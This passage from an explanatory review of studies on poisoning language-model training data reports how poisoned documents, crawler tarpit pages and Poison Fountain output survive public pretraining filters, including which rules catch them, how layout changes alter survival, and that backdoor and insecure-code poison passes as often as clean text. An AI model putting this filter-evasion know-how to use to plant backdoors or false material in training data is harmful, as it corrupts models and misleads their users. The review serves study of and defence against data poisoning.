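The difference probably depends partly on what the poison teaches. Clean conversations can easily shift a model's general preferences, but they contain little that contradicts a rule about a trigger they never mention. The studies also used different post-training data and different measures of success, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for larger models in general. Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose mostly worked better than imitations of a conversation, and such documents would also be harder to filter out by format. But Hu and colleagues added them to FineWeb after its filters had run, so their experiment, like that of Souly and colleagues, did not measure how many would have passed the filters.

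### Text and code made for crawlers

Some website owners now deliberately feed false or senseless material to AI crawlers, so the evidence no longer comes only from simulations. Zhang and colleagues collected or generated output from three tools that produce such material. Poison Fountain is a service that produces text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, but their pages can also end up in training data.

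Three annotators checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found errors in 68% of them. One program had the two branches of a conditional swapped, so it discarded values it should have saved. One news report named a baseball team that does not exist. Almost all of the code (99.7%) was free of syntax errors.

StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Of the files the annotators had checked, 66.5% contained errors before filtering, as did 65.2% of those that remained afterwards, so the filters barely changed the error rate. StarCoder2 takes its files from code repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies to the case where somebody uploads the code to a public repository.

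For text, the result depended on the pipeline:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes (generator trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

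Poison Fountain text survives C4 slightly more often than ordinary English text does, but survives FineWeb much less often. Among Common Crawl pages that pass the language filter, 46.8% survive C4 and 33.2% survive FineWeb. When the comparison includes all unfiltered pages, the poison seems to survive both pipelines much more often than ordinary text, because most of those pages are not in English.

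A rule that requires most words to contain a letter accounts for 97% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain text, and FineWeb removes none of it for being false. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removes genuine documentation even more often. Of the 27 checked texts that FineWeb kept, 23 contained errors.

DCLM-baseline's 0.1% does not show that it detected the poison either. It also rejected almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb's developers had already selected, and a pipeline this strict removes most bad text along with most other text.

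### Form and truth

The tarpit pages provide a cleaner test, because the same nonsense can appear in different layouts. Nepenthes generates text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the words just before it. The text sounds plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. Zhang and colleagues copied the page layout of another tarpit, built by a blogger, and filled it with Markov-chain text. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages. When the paragraphs no longer ended in punctuation, the share fell to 16.4%, although the text was no more nonsensical.

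Learned quality scores did not reliably separate Poison Fountain text from ordinary web text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates educational value, gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14). On its own, DCLM-baseline's classifier accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl. The text was also more predictable to a language model than typical FineWeb pages, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to keep it. A quality classifier did catch every poisoned text in the *Winter Soldier* test, where the poison was a visible jumble of words. A classifier trained to recognise good writing can reject bad writing, but it is not trained to detect mistakes in well-written text.

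Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks: film reviews with a backdoor, examples that make a programming assistant suggest insecure code, and a set meant to make an assistant obey harmful requests. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the same filters. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes more of the poisoned versions survived, for example because the addition made a very short document longer. Two of these sets were designed for fine-tuning, so they would not normally pass through a web pipeline. Still, the comparison shows that the filters do not generally remove poison with a proven effect more often than clean text.

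Checking truth automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.92, while the best model agreed with them at 0.57. Some models flagged about as many documents as the annotators did, but not the same ones. The models were worst at finding faulty logic, which requires reading the whole document. Stronger models might do better, but running them on trillions of tokens would be expensive.

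A blocklist of known errors would not help much either, because Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, and each error the annotators confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 documents collected. Developers can more easily filter pages by source, since people often announce these tools publicly. That works for disclosed addresses, but not for an ordinary website that quietly passes on the same material.

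### From the web archive to a released dataset

Some of this output has already reached Common Crawl, the archive that developers draw on. Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses where people said such tools were running, and checked what the archive had stored from each. In the first half of 2026, it archived 564 different documents of tool output from three of the addresses, all run by the tools' own developers. Most came from the Nepenthes maze, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five addresses contributed none, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or displaying their text only after a script had run.

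Archived pages do not automatically enter a training corpus, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb. The released version covers crawls up to June 2025, which are too early to include Poison Fountain pages but do include some from Nepenthes. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze across two of those crawls. One of these pages was among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that the researchers scanned. Its capture time matched the archive's record to the second, and FineWeb's language filter had classified the text as English with 98.5% confidence.

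One page out of 36 is about the same as the 3.0% of archived maze pages that the rebuilt pipeline kept. This match is reassuring about the method, though it rests on a single page. The page's survival is not evidence of harm, because one senseless page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to affect a model, and this one contains no backdoor trigger.

It is also unknown whether Poison Fountain could do any damage, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on its output. Backdoor experiments with 250 documents are of little use for predicting its effect, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's errors are all different and may largely cancel out, or simply add to the many mistakes already on the web. The audit did not cover ordinary code, so it does not show how much worse the poisoned files are.

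### Pipelines that outsiders cannot test

All these survival rates come from public pipelines. The companies that train the largest models do not publish everything they crawl or how they filter it, and Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both name this as a limitation. A private crawler may run scripts that Common Crawl does not run, and a private pipeline may delete comments, block known tarpits, rewrite most of its text or do none of these things. The public pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the same Poison Fountain text, so their average is a poor guide to how much a private pipeline would keep.

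Secrecy also creates uncertainty for the attacker. Open projects release their filters along with their data, so anyone can test a page against them before publishing it. An attacker targeting a private pipeline has to guess, and may not learn whether the poison got through until the finished model appears. Access to the filters may be of limited help, though, at least for comments. Graf and colleagues used a language model to improve their comments, with feedback from the actual Dolma 3 pipeline after every round, but it made no significant progress.
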